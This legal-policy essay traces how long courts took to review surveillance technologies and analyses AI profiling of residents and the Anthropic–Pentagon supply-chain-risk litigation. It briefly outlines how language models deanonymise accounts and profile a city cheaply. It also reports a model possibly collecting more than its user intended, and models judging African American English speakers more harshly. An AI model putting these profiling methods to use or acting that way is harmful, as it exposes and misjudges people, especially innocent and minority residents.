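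But the court did not examine whether the existing safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail. It also left in force the power to analyse data to avert a danger, because it found the complaints against that power inadmissible. That power accounted for about 2,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases a year.

### What the legislatures did next

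The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse's stay in force under stricter conditions until 30 September 2023, because the police there relied on the program. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that on the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that Bavaria would write its own law for a similar system. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes the wave of federal and state legislation that followed and places the judgment among nearly three dozen in which the court called for changes to a security law without rejecting the tool.

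These laws do not in themselves defy the court, which had allowed data analysis if legislators limited it. The dispute is about whether they did. In a September 2026 debate among legal scholars, Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, found it hard to understand why legislatures made so little use of the simplest limit the court had offered, choosing what data goes in. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the new laws are unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search, because they let police merge records of suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool with no time limits.

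Hesse changed its law in 2023. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the new law left essential rules to the police, and GFF filed a second complaint in June 2024. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that often advises the court, submitted its opinion in March 2026. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) treats the software as an AI system with particularly high risks and devotes a chapter to training AI on the data. The court has not yet ruled. A complaint against Bavaria, where the police had used the Palantir program for at least a year without a legal basis, has been pending since July 2025.

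North Rhine-Westphalia shows how a legislature can avoid a ruling by amending the law under challenge. GFF filed a complaint against the state's law in October 2022. The state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint. The complaint may well have prompted the changes, but the police can still use Gotham, and anyone who thinks the new version is also unconstitutional has to file a new complaint.

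An expert opinion submitted to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, criticised legislators for leaving the court to develop security law and then copying its limits into legislation. The Greens and the Left Party are now challenging Berlin's own police law in the city's constitutional court, netzpolitik.org reports under the heading *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*. The challenge covers data analysis, AI video surveillance and the training of AI on police data.

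The federal government has proposed similar powers for its own police and for criminal investigators. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated them on 8 July 2026 (*Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei*, 2026). Brüning (2026) objects in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* that the draft for criminal investigations sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's order. GFF (2026) warned in April that the government's drafts would also let police pass personal data to private companies to train AI. The government told the Bundestag that it had not yet decided to buy any analysis software for the two main federal police forces.

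Another federal law went further in September. The Bundestag voted in July to let the federal police compare faces with a database in real time, then voted again on 25 September because of a mishap in the first vote, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* reports that the Bundesrat then approved the law. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) considers many constitutional limits on such systems still unsettled, although the EU's AI Act generally classes police analysis tools as high-risk.

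### Strasbourg: easy to enter, hard to win

People in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, usually after they have lost in their national courts. The court cannot strike down a law, but its judgments oblige the state to remedy a violation.

The European Court of Human Rights allowed challenges to secret surveillance in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers objected to a 1968 law that let the intelligence services open mail and tap telephones without always telling the person afterwards. The German government replied that it had never watched any of them. The court held that they could still bring the case, because when surveillance is secret, the mere existence of a law permitting it can make a person a victim. Otherwise the state could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret. Almost exactly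 the same argument lost 5–4 in *Clapper*. In later cases, above all *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court added that the rule applies fully only where people have no effective remedy in their own country.

But the five lawyers then lost. The judges accepted that a democracy may need secret surveillance against spies and terrorists. They found that supervision by a parliamentary board and a special commission was sufficient, though they would have preferred supervision by a judge.

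In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, brought after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, journalists and rights groups challenged the British practice of intercepting internet traffic in bulk and then searching it. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found violations in 2018, and on 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber confirmed that the system had breached the right to privacy. A minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception, warrant applications did not state the kinds of search terms to be used, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for search terms linked to particular people.

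The Grand Chamber also held that bulk interception is lawful in principle if safeguards apply from beginning to end. In a separate opinion, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque thought this concession mattered more than the violation, because it accepted mass interception as a normal tool of government. His reading of its effect is fair. Britain had already replaced the condemned law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve bulk interception warrants, so the ruling required little change there. It also reassured other governments that they could run similar systems.

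*Glukhin v. Russia* concerned face recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him and stopped him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to announce a one-person demonstration. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, and Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights inferred it from the speed of the identification and the government's failure to deny it. On 4 July 2023 the court held that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society under the rule of law.

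The inference is useful to anyone who suspects that the police have used a tool they do not disclose. It did not stop the police in Moscow, because Russia had left the Council of Europe in March 2022 and passed a law to ignore later judgments.

### Luxembourg and the phone records of everyone

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, can annul EU laws, and national judges must set aside domestic laws that conflict with its rulings. Its longest dispute with governments has been about phone and internet records. A 2006 directive required member states to make companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued in Dublin the same year. On 8 April 2014 the court declared the directive invalid, mainly because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to a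 crime.

Many governments kept their national retention laws, arguing that the court had struck down only the directive. Britain passed an emergency statute in July 2014 to preserve its law. In December 2016, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the court held that EU law also forbids national laws that require general retention to fight crime. Germany passed a new retention law in 2015. Its regulator stopped enforcing that law in 2017, and the court found it unlawful in 2022.

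The court then partly relaxed its position. In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), brought by a French digital-rights group, it allowed governments to order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. It also allowed general retention of internet addresses to fight serious crime. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court applied the national security exception, accepting that the terrorist threat justified keeping everybody's records for a year. The prime minister has since renewed the order annually. An exception that a government can renew every year looks much like the rule the Court of Justice had rejected, although the French judges did require regular review. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that police may not use records kept for national security to investigate ordinary serious crime.

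On 30 April 2024, the full court went further in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case, which concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share copyrighted films and music. The court let states keep internet addresses to pursue even minor offences, provided that companies store them separately from other data, so that nobody can draw detailed conclusions about a person's life. In most cases officials may then match an address to a name without a judge's approval. The argument for this is strong, because the address may be the only trace of a crime committed entirely online, and an address alone reveals far less than a year's record of someone's movements. But the safeguard depends on how companies arrange their databases, which users cannot inspect.

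The judges never gave governments' non-compliance as a reason for softening the rule, and they kept the ban on general retention of location and call records for ordinary crime. But several governments brought the same objections back to the court in case after case, and each time they benefited from the old laws while they waited.

### Face recognition in Britain

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can review police conduct without waiting for a prosecution. In December 2017, Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, passed a police van that was scanning faces, and the following March he was near another at a protest. The cameras compared faces with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match, so no record of Bridges remained. South Wales Police did not dispute that they had probably scanned him, which was enough for him to bring a case.

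The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 11 August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. It also found that the force's privacy risk assessment was deficient. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the facial recognition software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer had kept its training data secret. The court rejected the claim that the scanning was disproportionate, because its effect on Bridges was slight.

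The police did not appeal. They rewrote their policies and resumed facial recognition, and by 2024 British forces were scanning several million faces a year. Much of this follows from the court's reasoning, because the judges called for better rules but did not limit how many people the police could scan. As in *Carpenter*'s aftermath, they weighed the harm to the individual before them, which stays slight no matter how many others are scanned.

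In 2024, police in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false face recognition match. In January 2026, the High Court heard challenges to the Metropolitan Police's face recognition policy from Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The Home Office had opened a consultation on a dedicated face recognition law in December 2025, more than five years after *Bridges*.

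### Faster, if there is a law to attack

The table gives both measures of delay. For Strasbourg and Luxembourg, it uses the first ruling on the law in question, even though neither court is a national top court. Where the start of the practice is uncertain, the delay runs from the date of the law that allowed it.

| Practice | Counted from | Time to first ruling | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
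| German census data sharing | Planned for 1983 | Before use | Before use |
| German covert computer searches | 2005, under a ministry instruction | 3 years (2008) | 3 years |
| Police data analysis in Hesse | 2017 | 6 years (2023) | 6 years; second complaint pending |
| Police data analysis in Hamburg | Never used | Before use | Before use |
| German mail and telephone surveillance | 1968 law | 10 years in Strasbourg (1978) | None from Strasbourg |
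| British bulk interception | 2000 law | 18 years (2018) | 16 years, by statute (2016) |
| EU data retention | 2006 directive | 8 years (2014) | 8 years; partly relaxed in 2020 and 2024 |
| Face recognition in Moscow | 2017 | 6 years (2023) | None |
| Face recognition in South Wales | 2017 | 3 years (2020), Court of Appeal only | 3 years, in part |

The German figures are lower than the ten years that geofence warrants took to reach the US Supreme Court, and far lower than the thirty-three for wiretaps. But they make the German procedure look somewhat faster than it is. In July 2026 the Constitutional Court was still examining Bavarian police powers, including preventive custody and the use of hand grenades, according to Abendzeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Bayerns Polizeigesetz* (2026). Bavaria had adopted most of those rules in 2017 and 2018.

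How soon courts review a surveillance power also depends on whether the state has clearly written it into law. Hesse's legislature did so in 2018, and the complaint followed within a year. Bavaria's police tested their program before any law mentioned it, so complainants had no provision to challenge. Britain had published the law behind its bulk interception in 2000, but its wording was so general that few people outside the government understood what it allowed until the Snowden leaks. *Klass* lets people challenge a secret practice without proving that it affected them, but they still have to know that the practice exists.

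## Government use of frontier AI and the Anthropic–Pentagon litigation

The German judges who reviewed Hesse's police software in 2023 had to imagine what self-learning systems might do with police records. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of what worried the judges. Because these models can process ordinary prose, an agency can use them to learn about people from posts, emails and case notes that older software could not interpret.

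### What language models add

Agencies have often collected more information than their staff could read. If an analyst needs two hours to read up on each resident of a city of 500,000, covering everyone takes a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. If a model instead reads 50,000 tokens (word fragments, equal to roughly 37,000 words) per resident at $2 per million tokens, the whole city costs $50,000. These round numbers are illustrative, but the agency could still afford the job even if the cost were ten times higher.

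Models also infer things that people never state. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each user's age, sex, income, location and four other attributes. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. GPT-4, the best of the nine, matched the answer key on its first guess 85% of the time and within three guesses 95% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast. People who had studied the same profiles wrote the answer key, so the study measured agreement with careful readers, who could be wrong about a user.

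Language models can also infer political views from text. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could identify an American politician's party from a single tweet more accurately than either experts or paid online workers. But politicians write to show which side they are on, so this is weaker evidence that a model could infer the views of residents who post mostly about other subjects.

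Removing names from records does not reliably hide people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of where and when a phone was used were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million users. That method needs structured data such as phone logs. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, shows how to identify people from free text. A model extracts clues to identity from an anonymous account, a search tool finds likely matches among known people, and a model compares the best candidates. In one test, the researchers linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of the matches it named being correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The Hacker News users in the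 test had mentioned their LinkedIn pages, which may make them easier to find than people who try to hide.

One wrong match in ten is a low error rate for research but a high one for policing. An agency that identified the owners of 100,000 anonymous accounts with that error rate would name the wrong person for about 10,000. Finding people who are rare in the population is even harder. Suppose 50 of a city's 500,000 residents are planning violence, and a model correctly classifies both dangerous and harmless people 99% of the time. It will flag nearly all of the 50 along with about 5,000 harmless residents, so about 99% of the people it flags will be innocent.

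Some errors also fall more heavily on particular groups. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) asked models to judge imaginary defendants from only a sample of their speech. The models convicted 69% of those who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard American English. Companies now sell stronger models than any in these studies, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do. Better models would also flag fewer harmless people, but when the target is one resident in 10,000, even 99.9% accuracy would produce ten false alarms for every true one.

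### A profile of every resident

Suppose a federal agency has a model write a profile of everyone in that city. The model uses records the government already holds, phone locations bought from data brokers, and public social media posts. It estimates each person's politics, religion, health and friends, and how likely they are to join a protest.

To decide whether this is a search, American courts would begin with how the agency got each ingredient.

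| Ingredient | Does the agency need a warrant to get it? |
|---|---|
| Licence, benefit and police records it already holds | No |
| Public social media posts | No |
| Sightings from plate readers | Courts disagree; most say no |
| Location records bought from a broker | No court has ruled |
| Location records demanded from a company | Normally yes, since *Chatrie* |
| Chatbot conversations demanded from a company | Probably |

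Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) describes how investigators have begun using chatbot histories in cases of arson, fraud and vandalism. In one case, prosecutors cited a defendant's question to ChatGPT about who is at fault when a cigarette starts a fire. In September 2025 federal agents obtained what may be the first warrant to identify an unknown person through their chatbot use. A suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and the warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that prompt. When the report was published, no federal court seemed to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat histories. *Chatrie*, a month later, made protection much more likely, because chats are at least as revealing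 as location data and people share both with companies through ordinary use.

An agency that leaves chats and compelled records out of a resident's profile needs no warrant for most of what remains. It would argue that analyzing lawfully obtained records is never a search, however sophisticated the analysis. Residents could reply that the profile reveals things no single record shows. Five justices accepted a version of this mosaic argument in *Jones*. The Congressional Research Service also quotes an appeals court that allowed a pole camera but warned about combining cameras with facial recognition or AI to build "a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life". Another judge suspected that AI-enhanced networks of license plate readers would eventually cross the constitutional line, but asked when they would.

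The residents could also cite *Kyllo*, in which Scalia rejected the idea that drawing inferences exempts the police from the Fourth Amendment, and *Carpenter*, which repeated the point. But in both cases the police had first obtained something protected, the heat reading in *Kyllo* and the phone records in *Carpenter*. If all the data in a profile is unprotected, the residents would be asking a court to hold for the first time that analysing lawfully obtained data can itself be a search. Existing precedent therefore favours the agency, though less so if it bought location data. In 2023, by contrast, Germany's Constitutional Court held that linking lawfully collected records needs its own justification.

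### When a model reads the Section 702 database

The profiles would reveal more if the agency could use the messages collected under Section 702. Congress limited access to Americans' messages by regulating "queries", which it defined as using "one or more terms" to retrieve them. FBI agents ordinarily need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before searching for an American.

The definition suits an agent who types in an email address. It is less clear what the definition requires when an agent, without naming anyone, asks a model to read the whole collection and report which Americans seem sympathetic to a foreign group. An agency could argue that it used no term relating to an American, and that a computer does not intrude on the sender when it passes over a message without showing it to anybody. Kerr made the second argument in defence of geofence warrants.

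The argument is weaker for a language model because its answer depends on the messages it has processed. An agent could use the model to learn what thousands of people wrote without opening any of their messages. A court could also treat the words of the agent's request as search terms, which would bring the request under the rules.

The rules would still have to specify how to count a request to an AI model. One request might examine every American in the database and appear in the FBI's yearly total as a single search, or not at all. Press reports that agencies used filtering tools outside the 2024 rules suggest that this could happen. The 2025 *Hasbajrami* ruling, which required a warrant, concerned searches that agents had run on one man by name or address. The judge reasoned that each search needs its own justification. That would be harder to satisfy for a request that covers everybody,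 since no agent could show probable cause for a whole database.

### Who would know, who could sue and what they could win

Almost no resident would learn of the city's profiles. Federal law requires notice to people whose phones the police tap and, in many cases, to customers whose bank records an agency demands. Neither requirement applies to buying data or rereading old files. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to publish a description of any system of records it searches by name, but a general description would not reveal that a model now writes the files. Law enforcement agencies can refuse to show people their own records, and most of the act does not bind city police.

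The same act restricts the records federal agencies may keep on how people use their First Amendment rights, which would cover guesses about a person's religion or protest activity. It exempts authorised law enforcement activity, so an agency that described its profiles as crime prevention would have a defence.

A resident who found out would still need a concrete injury to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whose political activities the Army might be recording said that its files deterred them from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected their suit 5–4, because being deterred by the mere existence of a surveillance programme was not enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them sue, because the agency had sent their reports to businesses.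 The majority found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because the false label had stayed in the agency's files. A model's wrong guess about a resident could likewise stay in a government file.

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not show that the government was listening to them. If the agency profiles everybody, residents will not have to prove that it singled them out. The ACLU could sue over the NSA's collection of phone records for the same reason. In Baltimore, activists sued after the police announced that planes would photograph the city by day. The full Fourth Circuit ruled for them in 2021, after Baltimore had ended the flights, holding that *Carpenter* forbids recording so much of a city without a warrant. The case shows that residents can challenge surveillance of a whole city when they know about it.

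What they could win depends on their position. A defendant might keep the profile out of a trial, but prosecutors could simply not mention it and rely on ordinary evidence that it led them to, and the good-faith exception might save the evidence anyway. A resident facing no charges could ask for an order to stop the profiling and delete the files, which would be the most useful remedy. Money is harder to get:

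- The Supreme Court has almost closed off suits for damages against federal officers who violate the Constitution.
- City police officers have immunity unless earlier cases clearly made their conduct unlawful, and no earlier case concerns AI profiles. The city itself could be liable if profiling was its official policy.
- Under the Privacy Act a person must prove a wilful violation and a financial loss.

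An intelligence agency could also invoke the state-secrets privilege and end the case before a judge reached any of this.

### Two limits in a contract

A supplier can limit how the state uses its technology where the law does not. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, tried to do this through its terms of use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

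Anthropic's terms were only written promises, because the company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The department accepted the terms for some time. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar clause standard for the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance,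 Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

The department's main argument was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth told Amodei in February that his concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had raised none and would never hold a "veto power" over the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even without any wish to sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also said Anthropic's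 leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception, a requirement a commander could reasonably object to.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said publicly during the dispute that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But the city profile is plainly mass surveillance, and much of it may be lawful. Anthropic's clause would have prohibited the profile, while the department's "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed whatever parts of it existing law permits. The two clauses would have had the same effect on mass surveillance only if all of it were illegal.

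### Two designations

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

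The formal determinations followed on 3 March, under two statutes that define supply chain risk differently. A 2010 law, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review orders under the 2018 act, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco.

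### Judge Lin's rulings

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her injunction did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeal later went on hold until the Washington court had ruled.

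Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on most of its claims. On the First Amendment, she held that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She relied on the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael's four-page memo, the government's only written justification, said the risk had risen partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

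The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term without public comment, and that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without consequences. Lin found this unpersuasive because the two restrictions were as old as that campaigning, and the department had been content with them. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, that the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

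She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She found that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access or change a model after delivery. The department tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

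Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and lost against some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case was pending. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the 19 May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

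On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read "manipulate" in its neutral sense of skilfully controlling something, so the act covers a supplier that shapes what its product will and won't do, whatever its motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report on the opinion, quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". It also quotes the court's response to the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model, which was that the company trains each new version and the department cannot keep using AI that is "trapped in amber".

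Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant hidden, hostile acts. She thought the majority's reading would let the department brand any contractor a security threat for openly enforcing a restriction it disliked. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint. Katsas's reading fits the breadth of "any person", but Henderson's fits the verbs and has the advantage of distinguishing an ordinary licence term from an attack.

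The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract in 2025 despite its views and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when the talks collapsed. The majority discounted Hegseth's insults as rhetoric and noted that his post addressed the term Anthropic had refused.

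The majority's chronology is good evidence that the department did not exclude Anthropic for its general views on AI safety. It is weaker evidence against Lin's narrower finding that officials wanted to punish the company for making this dispute public, because Amodei's public refusal and the end of the talks came within a day of each other. Lin was also reviewing broader measures, including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. These reached businesses that had nothing to do with the military, and a failed contract negotiation does little to explain them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act, which is closer to an ordinary choice of supplier.

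| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The section 3252 designation, the president's ban and the order to contractors | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Did the statute allow the designation? | No | Yes, 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it deny due process? | Yes | No; notice afterwards was enough |
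| May the government use AI for mass surveillance of Americans? | Not decided | Not decided |

The two statutory rulings are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. The rulings on retaliation and due process are much harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging the same officials in the same week. Henderson did not decide the First Amendment question.

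On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By 20 November, the court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

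A rehearing would not address the surveillance question either. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported Anthropic in Washington, but only Anthropic sued, as a supplier protecting its business and its right to speak. Nobody in either case claimed that the government had profiled them. Even if Anthropic wins every claim, the department may, as Lin acknowledged, buy from a company that sets no limits, and it could then use that company's model to profile a city.

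## How long the corrections took and how they failed

No court has decided whether the government may profile people with frontier AI, so earlier limits are the best guide to how long a new one might take. The numbers in brackets in the table are differences in calendar years from the start date, so *Carroll* appears as four years although it took three years and two months. A dagger means the start date is that of the disputed search or demand, although the police had probably used the method before.

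| Technology or practice | Who gained power | First state use | First top-court ruling | Correction | Did the challenger gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone wiretaps | State | 1895 | 1928 (33) | 1967 (72) | Olmstead no, Katz yes |
| Cars | Suspects | 1921† | 1925 (4) | Not applicable | No |
| Bank records | State | 1973† | 1976 (3) | 1978, statute, in part (5) | No |
| Dialled numbers | State | 1976† | 1979 (3) | 1986, statute, in part (10) | No |
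| Thermal imagers | State | 1992† | 2001 (9) | 2001 (9) | Won; case sent back |
| GPS trackers | State | 2005† | 2012 (7) | 2012 (7) | Won, then pleaded guilty |
| Phone searches on arrest | State | 2009† | 2014 (5) | 2014 (5) | Won; case sent back |
| Phone companies' location records | State | 2011† | 2018 (7) | 2018 (7) | Won, but stayed convicted |
| Geofence warrants | State | 2016 | 2026 (10) | 2026, in part (10) | Not so far |
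| NSA call records | State | 2001 | None | 2015, statute (14) | Yes, collection ended |
| Searches of Section 702 data | State | 2008 | None | None | No |
| Location data from brokers | State | By 2020 | None | None | No case |
| Phone encryption | Suspects | 2014 (Apple's change) | None | Not applicable | Depends on the state |
| German covert computer searches | State | 2005 | 2008 (3) | 2008 (3) | Yes |
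| German mail and phone surveillance | State | 1968 | 1978 (10) | None | No |
| British bulk interception | State | 2000 | 2018 (18) | 2016, statute (16) | Won after the law had changed |
| EU data retention | State | 2006 | 2014 (8) | 2014, later relaxed (8) | Yes |
| Police data analysis in Hesse | State | 2017 | 2023 (6) | 2023 (6) | Won; new law under challenge |
| Face recognition in Moscow | State | 2017 | 2023 (6) | None | Won; Russia ignores such rulings |
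| Face recognition in South Wales | State | 2017 | None | 2020, in part (3) | Won; scanning resumed |

Fifteen of the twenty cases reached a top court, after 3 to 33 years (median 7). The fourteen corrections took 3 to 72 years (median 7.5). Courts made ten of them and legislatures made four. These figures exclude the German census law and Hamburg's police law because judges ruled on those laws before anyone used them.

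The median of seven years to a first ruling is probably too low. For the seven of nine American rulings marked with a dagger, the count starts at the disputed search, but police may have begun using the method much earlier. In *Miller*, Justice Powell called the use of bank records a long-established technique, so agents were reading them well before 1973. If police had used each of the seven methods for five years before the disputed search, the median would rise to ten years.

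For wiretaps, the choice of start date can also make the delay look too long. Counting from the Prohibition agents of the 1920s instead of New York's detectives would greatly shrink the range but leave both medians unchanged.

Choosing famous cases distorts the figures more. A case usually becomes famous because a top court ruled on it, and a method that no court has examined has no interval to count. Four of the practices that gave the state more power have not been corrected. If all four take longer than ten years, the median time to correction rises to 9.5 years. Methods that are still secret cannot appear in the table.

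### Should courts wait until a technology settles?

Kerr argued in 2011 that courts should usually wait before ruling on a new technology. To restore an earlier balance, a judge has to know how far the technology has shifted it, which is hard while people are still finding uses for the technology. His main example is *Olmstead*. The telephone's place in daily life kept changing for decades afterward, and the Supreme Court took 39 years to abandon that ruling. Kerr thinks the Court would have reached the result of *Katz* considerably sooner if it had left the question for a later case.

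He gives two further reasons. Congress is more likely to write rules when courts have not, and it can revise its rules more easily than courts can revise theirs. Since *Davis* in 2011, defendants have had little reason to challenge a precedent, so an early mistake may now be harder to undo than it was in 1928.

In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the justices disagreed about how soon courts should rule on new technology. A California city had read text messages that a police officer, Jeff Quon, sent on a pager it had given him. The Court held that the city had acted reasonably, but did not decide whether the Fourth Amendment protects such messages. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that judges risk error if they say too much about a technology "before its role in society has become clear". Justice Antonin Scalia thought a court has to answer a question if the case depends on it, and he called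 changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

Kerr replied that Scalia had done something similar in *Kyllo*, where the rule on thermal imagers lasts only until the public generally uses them. Ten years later, shops were selling, for about $50, thermometers that read heat from a distance, and Kerr was no longer sure that police needed a warrant to use one. A court that rules early can limit the damage by making its rule temporary, but Kerr prefers that courts wait.

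*Olmstead* supports Kerr less than he suggests. Four justices disagreed with Taft in 1928, knowing what he knew. Taft's main reason, that the Fourth Amendment protects material things, had little to do with how many people owned a telephone, so more years of experience with telephones might not have changed his vote. Kerr can still point out that Stewart's opinion in *Katz* relied on how important the public telephone had become.

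The rulings on company records are a better example of an early mistake that hardened into precedent, though Kerr, who defends those rulings, does not use them this way. *Smith* came three years after the police recorded the numbers, and *Carpenter* limited its reach 39 years later, the same interval as between *Olmstead* and *Katz*. Waiting would hardly have helped here either, because the telephone was already a century old in 1979 and looked like a settled technology. The trouble came from the internet, which made the old rule apply much more widely.

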